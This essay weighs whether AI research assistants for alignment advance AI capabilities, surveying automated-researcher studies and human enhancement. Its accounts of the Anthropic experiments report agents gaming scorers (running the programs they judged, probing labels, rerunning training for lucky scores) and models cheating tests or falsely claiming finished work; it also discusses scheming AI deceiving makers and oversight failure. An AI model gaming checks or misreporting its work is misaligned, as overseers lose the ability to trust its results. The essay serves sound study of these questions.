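# Whether building AI research assistants for alignment is itself a capabilities advance

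## The two routes and the objection to using AI

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, even when those systems are more capable than people. Some people who follow the field doubt that researchers will finish this work before such systems arrive, and they have proposed two ways to speed it up. The AI-assistance route is to have AI systems do a growing share of the research. The biological route is to raise the intelligence of the human researchers, for example through embryo selection or gene editing.

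Critics of the AI-assistance route object that it needs more capable AI before it can deliver much alignment research. They argue that anyone taking this route would first have to advance the technology that alignment research is meant to make safe, whereas making a person smarter doesn't make any AI system more capable. The dispute is over whether this is true and, if so, how much it matters.

### Alignment research, capabilities and research agents

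Alignment research includes looking for ways to train a chatbot out of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. It also includes very different work, which *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides into three kinds with automation in mind. Empirical research means designing and running experiments. Conceptual research is theory and judgement about what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct work makes one particular system more aligned, for instance by improving its training data. Cotton-Barratt thinks current AI agents are best suited to empirical work. He counts benchmark design as conceptual, although empirical and conceptual work are closely linked in practice. A claim that AI can "do alignment research" may therefore be true of running the experiments but not of deciding what they should measure.

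Capabilities are what AI systems can do. If a model could only fix a bug in one file and can now rewrite a whole program, it has gained a capability, however people use it. Capabilities research is work that enables AI systems to do more.

A research agent is an AI system that does research with little human help, including planning, coding, running experiments and writing up the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built theirs from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each agent one alignment failure to work on, such as deception or sycophancy. The agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training another model on a single chip, checked the result against safety benchmarks and tried again. Across ten kinds of failure, the best methods significantly reduced the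 problem while largely preserving the trained model's general ability. Anthropic justifies the work in its announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), on the grounds that automation would let safety research keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Apart from the benchmarks, though, little in the agents' process is specific to safety, and a capabilities researcher would want an assistant with much the same skills.

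### The AI-assistance route

Jan Leike, who led the alignment team at OpenAI, set out the plan for a "minimal viable product for alignment" in March 2022. The term comes from the software business, where a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that does its job. Leike's version is an AI system just aligned and capable enough to help align its successors. People may be unable to work out by themselves how to control something far more intelligent than they are. Under Leike's plan, they instead solve the smaller problem of building a system they can trust with research. That system helps them align a somewhat more capable one, which helps with the next, and so on. The first system doesn't need to outdo the best human experts, because it can work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It also doesn't need to be perfectly aligned, as long as it produces useful ideas often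 enough and people can recognize them.

That last condition matters a great deal. Leike thinks alignment research is much easier to judge than to produce, so a person, perhaps with AI help, could pick the one good proposal out of a hundred. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a reply to a later version of the plan, grants that this might be true, but lists ten well-known pieces of alignment research and predicts that experts would disagree about which are promising. If people cannot agree on existing work, sorting through an AI's output will not be quick either.

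By July 2023 the plan had become company policy. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the alignment of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. The team would first have to align the automated researcher itself. It planned to have AI systems help people judge answers too difficult for people to judge alone, and to use those judgements as the training signal. The team would then automate the search for bad behaviour in the resulting model and for suspicious features in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

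In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP, Leike said he expected AI to take over one type of task after another from everyone on the team, rather than replace the staff one by one. He sorted the tasks into two groups. Implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results is ordinary machine learning work, the same whether the aim is a safer model or a stronger one. Working out which experiments would improve human oversight, or how to make progress in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network), is specific to alignment. Leike thought machine learning in general would get very good at automating the ordinary work, which left his team to automate the rest.

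He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, and the arithmetic shows why. Suppose the automated share of the work takes up no human time. If people still do a fraction *h* of the work behind each result, the same staff can produce 1/*h* times as many results. Automating half the work therefore only doubles output, while automating 90% multiplies it by 10, 99% by 100, and 99.9% by 1,000. These are upper limits, because people also need time to check the machine's work and experiments take time to run. This matters to the dispute because the largest gains come only when people have almost nothing left to do, and a system that can take over almost everything a researcher does is hard to describe as anything other than a general research agent.

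Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI spoke of research tasks done "under human direction" and of "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #193*, Anthropic has warned in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

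### The biological route

The biological route has far fewer people working on it and no product yet. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) favors germline engineering, or growing a baby from a cell whose genome carries many variants associated with high IQ. Biologists might obtain such a cell by editing stem cells, selecting among chromosomes, or running repeated rounds of genetic recombination and selection in the laboratory. Existing genetic scores explain a little more than a ninth of the variation in IQ, so selecting on the score changes IQ about a third as much as it changes the score (the square root of a ninth). Ten standard deviations of selection would then raise IQ by a bit over three standard deviations, or some 50 points. He aims higher, for many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level he estimates at one person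 in a trillion. For adults, he discusses editing genes in brain cells, with an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations, transplanting neurons, and linking brains with electrodes. He calls strong amplification the only way forward for humanity, even though children made by his preferred method would first have to grow up. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superhuman AI, presents enhancement as one of the most hopeful strategies for solving alignment. The reasoning is that the problem looks too hard for today's researchers to get right on the first critical try, that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might manage it, and that humans share basic motivations with one another in a way that machines do not.

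### Capabilities externalities and differential progress

Safety work can make AI more capable without anyone intending it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, called such side effects capabilities externalities. In their example, two researchers raise a model's poor safety score by the same amount. One leaves the model's general abilities unchanged, while the other uses a method that also makes the model better at reasoning and at tasks of every sort. It is unclear whether the second researcher has made the world any safer, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

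Work on truthfulness can easily advance capabilities, because a developer can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, and accuracy is a capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise people who want a clear gain in safety to work instead on honesty or calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right). They also ask researchers to report how much any new method changes both the safety measure and some stand-in for general ability.

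The term "externality" fits research agents a little awkwardly. An externality is a side effect, but developers make an AI system good at research deliberately, as a means of advancing alignment. The capability counts as an externality only because they want it for that purpose and would gladly do without its other effects.

Differential progress means speeding up protective work relative to dangerous work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea as "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrived and in what order, so that vaccines, for example, would arrive before biological weapons. He considered an advance that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral, unless it came from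 a country one had reason to trust. By that standard, a research agent that doubled the pace of both alignment and capabilities research would bring no differential progress.

Bostrom's list of technologies worth accelerating does not fully support either camp. It includes intelligence augmentation, which suits supporters of the biological route. But it also includes superintelligence, which he argued could help with other threats and whose dangers people would have to face "at some point no matter what".

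### Built-in and downstream costs

When critics say that the AI-assistance route "advances capabilities", they may mean either of two capabilities externalities. A built-in externality comes from making the means itself, before anyone uses it. A downstream externality depends on who uses the finished means and how. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine that the makers finish the means and lock it in a vault. Any new ability that AI systems have gained by then is built-in, and any they gain after someone opens the vault is downstream.

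Suppose an alignment group pays for the design of a faster chip so that it can run more experiments. If the chip stayed locked in a vault, it would not change what any AI system can do, so all of its harm is downstream, in the larger models that other buyers will train on it. That harm could still be large, because everyone who trains AI wants faster chips and the group would come under enormous pressure to sell. The harm counts as downstream because someone could in principle avoid it, even if no one does.

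Discovering an interpretability method that shows which parts of a network produce a given behaviour, by contrast, makes no model more capable, unless the discoverers had to train a stronger model to find it. But publishing the method already counts as a use, because an engineer can then use it to find out why a model fails at long calculations and fix the problem. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* says in a footnote that many of the insights needed to build an aligned system would probably also make it easier to build powerful AI of any kind, so some alignment research could do harm if it spread. The discoverers lose almost all control over that risk once they publish.

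When the cleverer colleague joins the group, no AI system immediately becomes more capable, whether she owes her talent to luck or to gene editing. She may later leave for a job in capabilities research, and the cleverer she is, the more she could contribute there, so the downstream harm could be large. It would depend on her own decisions, which nobody else can control by locking her away.

A research agent is different from all of these. Even if its makers locked it away the day they finished it, the world would still contain an AI system that can do research no earlier AI system could do, and a team of engineers who know how to build another. No promise about how the agent will be used can undo that downside, and the effects of later uses add to it.

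### The objection and its premises

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* states the objection most directly. It uses "AI research assistant" throughout instead of "alignment research assistant", arguing that nobody is likely to find a way to build an assistant that is useful for alignment research but useless for AI research in general. If OpenAI trained a model that could help its alignment team with hard problems in interpretability, could the rest of the company also use it to speed up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people in every area)? If so, how much faster would that work go, and would the company use the model this way?

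Two arguments support the pessimistic answer. The first is that an unaligned AGI is probably much easier to build than an aligned one, so it would be surprising if a research assistant helped more with safety than with AGI development. This argument is weaker than it looks, because which problem a tool speeds up more depends on where the work in each gets stuck, not just on how hard each one is. The essay partly concedes this, allowing that a tool that sped up capabilities research more than alignment research could still do good on balance, depending on the subproblems, though the author has trouble imagining how. The second argument is that solving alignment seems to require good reasoning about human goals and values, a grasp of the most advanced machine learning engineering, and an ability to handle a process that may be working against its overseers. These domains differ so much that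 a system able to help with all of them would already be close to an AGI.

The essay describes two ways to proceed. Developers could try to build an assistant that is better at alignment research than at capabilities research. Or they could build one that is better at capabilities research and use it only for alignment, which would require tight security and great discipline from a company whose products give it strong reasons to speed up all its work. Restricting the assistant's use addresses only the downstream costs, because the assistant already exists by the time the restriction applies. Only an assistant that really was better at alignment research could reduce the built-in cost.

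The essay leaves biological enhancement out of account. Once one sets the objection beside the biological route, it becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Useful help with alignment research takes a general research agent.
2. Building a general research agent advances AI capabilities.
3. That advance would not have happened anyway.
4. Biological enhancement has no such built-in cost.

*Conclusion:* other things equal, the biological route is preferable.

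Premise (2) holds only if the agent is better than existing ones, or if others can learn from the way it is made. Research agents of some sort already exist, and building another copy of one advances nothing. The premise can look true by definition because a research agent is an AI system with a certain ability, but that isn't enough to make it an advance. Premise (3) concerns the counterfactual effect of building the agent, which is the difference between what happens if it is built and what would have happened otherwise. Premise (4) is only about making cleverer people, so the fact that clever people sometimes build AI doesn't refute it. It also has to exclude brain emulation, the simulation of a scanned brain on a computer. Benson-Tilsen includes brain emulation in his survey, but he warns that even partial success could be a major advance towards AGI.

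The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that advancing capabilities is bad while alignment remains unsolved. Hendrycks and Mazeika would not accept this without qualification, since they regard the overall effect of greater capabilities on safety as mixed. Without this assumption, the four premises describe a difference between the routes but give no reason to prefer either. The argument also holds only "other things equal", and the routes differ in how soon they could produce results and how much they could produce. Someone could therefore accept every premise and still choose AI assistance because the gain to alignment would outweigh the harm from advancing capabilities.

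Defenders of AI assistance more often attack a premise. The narrow-tools reply is that (1) is false. A narrow tool is an AI system that is useful for a limited kind of task, such as checking proofs, but can't do research in general. If a collection of these would give alignment researchers the help they need, nobody has to build the general agent for their sake. The built-anyway reply is that (3) is false. Leike himself gave this reply. He granted that a system close in design to his might speed up AI progress more than alignment, but expected machine learning research to be automated regardless. Either reply, if correct, would defeat the argument. The built-anyway reply may justify less than its defenders want, however. Hendrycks and Mazeika, writing a few months after Leike, considered researchers who think they must advance capabilities in order to study safety, and suggested that they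 leave this to the rest of the field and use the results when they come. If general research agents are coming whatever alignment researchers do, alignment researchers have a good reason to use them but a much weaker reason to build them.

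## Whether useful help with alignment takes a general research agent

Whether premise (1) is true depends on which part of alignment research needs help. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people judge it. Some work aims simply to raise a number. Other work resembles ordinary science, where people argue about what an experiment means and then run another one. In conceptual work, people can only think and argue. A finer division suits the premise better: engineering, running experiments, proposing methods, judging results, and conceptual work. Capabilities research needs nearly all the skills used in the early items on this list, and fewer of those used in the later ones.

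### The skills each kind of work takes

Engineering means writing the code that trains models, prepares data and scores answers. It takes programming skill and knowledge of machine learning. As Leike pointed out, the work is the same whether the aim is safety or capability. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls such tasks crisp, meaning that anyone can verify success and experts agree on the right answer.

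Running experiments also takes planning and the ability to notice and diagnose failures. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a promising idea that scores terribly because the updates to the network became uncontrollably large during training. An evolutionary search, which keeps or discards ideas by their scores alone, may abandon the whole approach. An agent built on a language model can read the training logs, change a setting and run the experiment again. The paper adds that such agents improve whenever language models get better at planning and analysing experiments, while evolutionary search does not. If so, getting a better assistant for alignment experiments means getting a more capable general model, which is close to what premise (1) claims.

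To propose methods, a researcher needs to know the literature and have some sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Alignment and capabilities researchers read different papers, but a general model has learned from both. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) thinks AI is rapidly taking over the technical execution, and that the bottleneck is now the work of turning vague worries into precise questions and choosing between research directions. He thinks AI can help brainstorm formal versions of a worry, but someone still has to decide whether a version captures the right concern. In March 2026, he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

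The two fields differ more in how researchers judge results. A capabilities researcher can usually train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model will do something harmful once people rely on it, and cannot safely find out by letting it try. As Bowkis and colleagues explain, the researcher has to use proxies, such as behavioural tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a network's internal activity, and then judge how much they reveal about how the model will behave in use. This takes all the statistical skill of capabilities research and a further kind of judgement. Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that other fields have hard-to-judge work too. Companies want AI that can devise business strategies or cure cancer, so they will spend heavily on learning to evaluate such work. But he recognizes that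 this ties alignment research closely to capabilities research and may worry people who care about capabilities externalities.

Conceptual work includes identifying ways AI could go wrong, defining terms such as "agency" precisely, and building safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Capabilities research needs less of this work because its goals are easier to state. People also have a poor record of judging conceptual work, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest. Carlsmith assumes that safe superintelligence will require much more conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an "alignment MVP" without major conceptual advances. He borrows the term from Leike but defines it more strictly, as an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He proposes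 automating the empirical work first, then using that labour to test ways of supervising AI on the conceptual work. For instance, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on oversight methods, or study a model's internals for signs that it is hiding something.

A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that normal science also requires conceptual thinking. That seems right, since somebody has to decide what an experiment measures before running it. This makes Carlsmith's order of work harder to carry out, because an agent with no grasp of concepts would also be a poor experimenter.

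The comparison of skills mostly supports the critics. An agent that could do the engineering, run the experiments and make the proposals for alignment would have most of the skills capabilities research needs. Where the two fields differ, alignment requires more ability.

### Whether safety is a separate target

Two researchers with the same skills can work towards different ends. But if making a model safer mostly meant making it more capable, even an agent that worked only on safety would be doing capabilities research.

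Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how far this is so for existing safety benchmarks. They began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, covering things like mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge. They rescaled each test to have mean 0 and variance 1 and put the results in a matrix *B*, with one row for each model. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, PC₁. A model's position along it is its general capability score:

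capabilities scoreᵢ = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured about 71% of the variance between the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models on each safety benchmark, flipping the scoring where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means that the more capable model is always safer, and −1 means that it is always less safe. For comparison, pairs of capability tests correlated at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low.

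| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Better understanding of long passages (used in research on overseeing AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common human misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Better-rated answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Fewer US stereotypes | 0.29 |
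| GCG attacks | More resistance to computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Less knowledge of use in biological attacks | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. This makes it tempting to present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice called "safetywashing".

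Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended calibration as a safer thing to work on, but whether it tracks accuracy depends on the formula used to measure it. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common measure, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across language models, while root mean squared calibration error correlated with it at only 0.20. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's real chance of being right at a given level of confidence. This second term is 0.24 at *p* = 0.6 and 0.09 at *p* = 0.9, so a more accurate model gets a better (lower) Brier score even if it is no better calibrated.

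These correlations are limited evidence about research. They compare different models, so they cannot show whether a particular training method that raises a safety score also makes the model more capable. Researchers could check by comparing the same model with and without the method, but Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to ignore norms requiring such checks once a benchmark becomes popular. Many alignment researchers work on transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model), which Ren and colleagues left out because those areas had no well-established benchmarks.

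Later work mostly suggests that safety is separable from capability, but not that it is a single trait. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment scores across 21 models, and −0.16 when the sample grew to 40. Among models from the same organization, the correlations varied in sign and averaged close to zero. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that a common factor explained 28.2% of the variance across alignment evaluations, more than expected by chance, and that this finding held after controlling for capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites the MASK benchmark, whose developers found no correlation between honesty and general capability.

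"Safe" means different things in different benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks over 134 models and needed three factors to explain the results. One factor was strictness. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests did badly on a test of whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models consistently, but safety tests with the same label did not. An agent told to make a model "safer" therefore needs a person to specify which kind of safety, and improving a model's score on one kind may lower its score on another.

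An agent could pursue plenty of safety targets without making the model it trains more capable. But premise (1) is about the researcher, not the results of the research. An agent needs much the same skills to reduce sycophancy as to raise a mathematics score, even if the two scores are unrelated.

### Nine agents and one number

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme show what general agents can already do for alignment. In the first, published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave agents a problem called weak-to-strong generalization. A weak model labels the training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels without seeing the correct ones. The weak model stands in for human supervisors and the strong one for a future AI that is smarter than they are.

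Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the student with its teacher and with what it could have achieved given correct labels:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the student gets 75% when trained on the teacher's labels but would get 80% if trained on correct ones. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points in the gap, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

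Both models were small open Qwen models, with about half a billion and four billion parameters, and the task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then ran nine agents on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and access to a shared forum for findings, a code store and a remote server that scored its attempts. After five days, or 800 hours in total across the agents, the best PGR was 0.97. The run cost about $18,000.

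The comparison between the agents and the two people was uneven. If the people worked eight hours a day, they put in about 112 hours between them, roughly a seventh of the agents' time, and they were tuning known methods rather than inventing new ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked, which let them adapt to the test. Some agents cheated on a coding task by running the programs they were supposed to judge, so they no longer needed the teacher's labels. Others worked out which labels were right by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was extreme, around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

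The methods had mixed results on other tasks, which are a fairer test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline for coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. Anthropic then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and got no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, corrects the labels using the strong model's own predictions, trains on the result and repeats. On the production data, the strong model's initial predictions gave too weak a signal to correct much.

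Anthropic warns against treating these agents as general-purpose alignment scientists, since it chose a problem with an unusually clear measure of success. But the agents' generality still seemed to matter. In development runs, Wen and colleagues found that a fixed sequence of steps (propose, plan, code, test, analyse) worked worse than letting the agents organize themselves. Agents that could choose their own steps would run a small experiment to check an uncertain idea before running a full one. The comparison was preliminary, but it is evidence that an agent does better when it can plan for itself, even on a task with a single score to improve.

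### Ten measurable failures

In the second study, from August 2026, Chen and colleagues set agents to work on ten alignment failures. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and they had to improve a small model on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers calculated how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score an agent closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. An agent that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would get 20%, and an agent that made no progress on one of the benchmarks would get zero. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting one badly designed test. The agents also could not copy answers from a stronger model, so any gain had to come from their training method.

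For each of the ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also improved behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the failure.

To compare the agents with people, Anthropic collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year of experience in technical safety work and a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they performed, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150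 scored methods, so some luck helped it. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to how well they did.

The researchers also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, though this check could miss drops of around 11 points. Instruction-following fell in the winning model for each of the ten failures, by as much as 12 points, so these methods don't look like capabilities research.

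In a further trial, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score in the simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This trial is much closer than anything in the first study to Leike's plan, in which each AI system helps align a stronger one.

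Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only failures that someone has already learned to measure, that the measures are proxies for behaviour in real use, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. Agents cheated again, though less than before. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in most of these an agent had rerun the same training in the hope of a lucky score.

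Both studies used general-purpose models that Anthropic had not built for alignment. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* announces that the company has released the software so that others can align their own models. Someone who replaced the software's safety benchmarks with tests of reasoning would have a tool for capabilities research.

This shows that general agents are enough for some useful work. Premise (1) is the stronger claim that useful work requires a general agent, and neither study tested a more limited system on the same problems. The agents also fell well short of being complete researchers, since people chose the problems, built the benchmarks and decided what counted as success. If this is the help that alignment researchers need, it takes an agent with broad skills, but not one that can run a research programme by itself.

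### Smart enough to be dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think help of this kind would not be enough. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. If the problem is too hard for today's best researchers, an AI that could solve it would have to be better than they are at understanding minds and at foreseeing how a plan might fail. Those abilities would also help it deceive its makers if it wanted to. Nobody could trust its solution without already knowing it was aligned, which is what its makers wanted its help to achieve.

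The reply is that no single AI has to solve the whole problem. Many trustworthy agents could each do a bounded project, such as testing an oversight method or tracing how a network produces an answer, while people or other agents check the results. Carlsmith aims for agents about as good as the top human experts, and points out that building them can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build these agents, and then use them to finish faster. He also expects any AI capable of taking control from people to be capable of expert alignment research, so he infers that somebody will probably have AI good enough to help before any such takeover.

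That inference is not enough to support the reply. If every dangerous AI can also do alignment research, AI becomes able to help no later than it becomes dangerous. But both might happen at the same time, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The reply works only if there is a period when agents are good enough to help but still too weak to do great harm if they turn out to be misaligned.

The two Anthropic studies show that such a period exists for bounded problems with clear measures. Whether it exists for alignment as a whole depends on how far the problem can be divided into parts that ordinary experts could do and check. Carlsmith allows that it may not divide this way, and that no amount of work at the level of top human experts might be enough. In that case, he says, people should either never build superintelligence or turn to enhanced human labour. His main example is brain emulation, since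 such minds might have human-like values by default. He supports cautious work on this but worries that it would require holding back AI for longer than people would manage.

### When the checking is the hard part

If the work is divided among many agents, someone still has to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail at this step, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage it. The purpose of the research is to decide whether the next AI system is safe to use, and that requires a single estimate of the risk based on a great deal of imperfect evidence. They call this estimate an overall safety assessment. Making one involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

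Bowkis and colleagues expect an agent's mistakes on such tasks to be harder to find than a human researcher's. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the errors that survive will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would, such as putting the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test to the model taking it. Current models misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

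Even if every paper is sound, the evidence may also mislead, because agents that share the same weights and training are likely to share blind spots. If a new model starts out equally likely to be harmless or secretly scheming, and ten independent papers each double the odds that it is harmless, the chance that it is scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. But if all ten papers rely on one assumption about how models work, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it is false and the papers are worthless, the risk is about 5%, some fifty times higher. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the bad assumption, but with a powerful enough AI, people might discover it only after deploying the system.

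This complicates premise (1) by making "useful help" harder to achieve. Existing agents are good at crisp tasks, and capabilities research has many of them. Developers know least about how to train agents to make the judgements that alignment depends on. Human approval is not a reliable training signal for these judgements, and success on easier tasks may not carry over to them. A more capable agent might do better, but it would also produce more complicated work for people to check. Carlsmith's hope that automated experiments can improve the methods of checking may still be right, though the results would need interpreting too.

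*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), questions whether a lack of ability holds alignment research back. It argues that useful automation depends mainly on institutional capacity and that the main barriers are structural. The paper criticizes a "big" version of the case for automation, which assumes that alignment research will speed up as AI gets more capable, and so will keep pace with the growing danger. On that assumption, some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months.

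That might mean enough qualified people to review the agents' findings, access to the models that need studying, or somebody with the authority to delay a release when the findings are bad. Wen and colleagues say instead that alignment has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, and their agents do supply research labour. Both could be true at different stages, since nine agents that produce a hundred times as many results will quickly reach the limit of what an organization can assess and act on.

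If the position paper is right about the main limit, it weakens the case for AI assistance more than simply refuting premise (1) would. Alignment researchers would gain little from a more capable agent until the institutions around it improved, but the world would still face all the risks of its being built. Spending money on reviewers and on access for outside researchers would help more, without making any AI system more capable.

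## Whether narrow tools would be enough

The narrow-tools reply to premise (1) is that AI systems far more limited than a research agent could give alignment researchers the help they need. Its defenders have to show that such tools would do enough of the work and that building them would advance AI capabilities less than building an agent would. Both claims depend on how the tools are narrow.

### Four senses of "narrow"

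Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes narrow AI as AI that developers deliberately train for one task or a few, and that needs retraining for anything else. A chess program is an example. This description combines narrow training with narrow ability, but narrow training can produce broad ability. OpenAI trained its early GPT models on a single task, predicting the next word of a text, and the resulting models could translate, write code and answer questions about almost anything.

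A tool can also be narrow only because its use is restricted. Suppose a company puts a general model behind an interface that accepts only proofs to check. Customers get a narrow tool, but the model is as capable as before, and an employee or thief with direct access to it could use it without that restriction.

Finally, a tool can be narrow in agency, meaning it doesn't pursue goals or act on its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions a system can take) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They argue that an AI needs all three before people could lose control of it, so removing any one would avert most of that risk. Aguirre likewise wants "Tool AI" that doesn't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A system could meet either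 standard and still know more about machine learning than any person.

Only narrow ability reliably keeps the built-in cost low. A rule about permitted use affects only the downstream cost. Leaving out goals makes a system less dangerous in itself, but someone else may add them later. The reply also refutes premise (1) only if the tool's abilities are narrow. Developers may still use a general model to build a narrow tool. Bengio and colleagues mention distillation, in which developers train a small specialized model on the outputs of a large general one. This adds nothing to the built-in cost if the large model already existed.

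### Language models under human direction

The essay *Cyborgism* (2023) proposes speeding up alignment research without autonomous agents by using base models, which are language models trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Their output drifts off topic and loses coherence over long documents. They also lack a stable representation of the present situation and respond very differently to nearly identical prompts. A capabilities researcher would treat these traits as faults to repair, but each repair makes the model more like an agent. The essay instead proposes leaving the model as it is and having a person supply what it lacks. Its main example is Loom, a program that displays many possible continuations of a text as branches of a tree, so that the user can follow the promising ones and discard the rest.

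Erratic output is an advantage when only the best result counts. If each continuation has a 2% chance of containing a useful idea, fifty of them have a 64% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), though somebody has to read all fifty. A more reliable model that always gave the obvious answer would be less helpful.

The method suits conceptual work, such as spotting a resemblance between two problems or turning a formal argument into an intuitive one. Anthropic's automated researchers were least useful for this kind of work. It is unclear how much the method helps. *Cyborgism* calls much of its evidence anecdotal, and the detailed testimony comes from one enthusiast, a pseudonymous researcher called Janus.

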